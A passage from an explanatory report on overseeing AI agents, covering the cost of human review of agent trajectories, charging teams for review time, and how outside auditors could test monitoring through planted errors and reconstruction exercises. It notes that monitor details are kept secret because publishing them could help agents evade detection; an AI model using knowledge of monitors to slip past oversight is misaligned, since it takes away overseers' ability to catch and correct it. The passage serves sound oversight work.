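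At an assumed $60 an hour, the 2,523.5 hours of daily review in the worked example would cost about $151,000, which is 15 cents for each trajectory, or about $1,600 for each true alert. A company could charge each team for the review time its agents use, which would encourage teams to choose narrower permissions and better monitors. The charge might also tempt teams to label risky work as safe, so someone outside the team would have to assign the risk levels.

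Outside auditors could check much of this. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers explain who performs oversight and what powers they have, and provide representative records, outputs from monitors, near misses and evidence that the controls operated. An auditor could compare the number of cases with the hours worked and check whether the company slowed its agents when the workload exceeded the limit. She could also choose and plant errors herself, so that the company could not prepare reviewers for a familiar set.

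*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests another test, in which reviewers reconstruct what happened in completed work and identify where someone could have intervened. An auditor could measure the reviewers' accuracy and how long they take. The test would be especially useful for groups of agents, where a reviewer may understand each record but not how the records fit together.

Companies can reasonably keep some details of their monitors secret, since publishing them could help people or agents evade detection. Barrett and colleagues propose giving trusted auditors controlled access to such material and telling the public that it exists. Even with full access, an auditor could not tell how many unfamiliar anomalies everyone had missed. Auditors would also have limited capacity. The six people who examined DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on a single round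 of review, working mainly from published documents.
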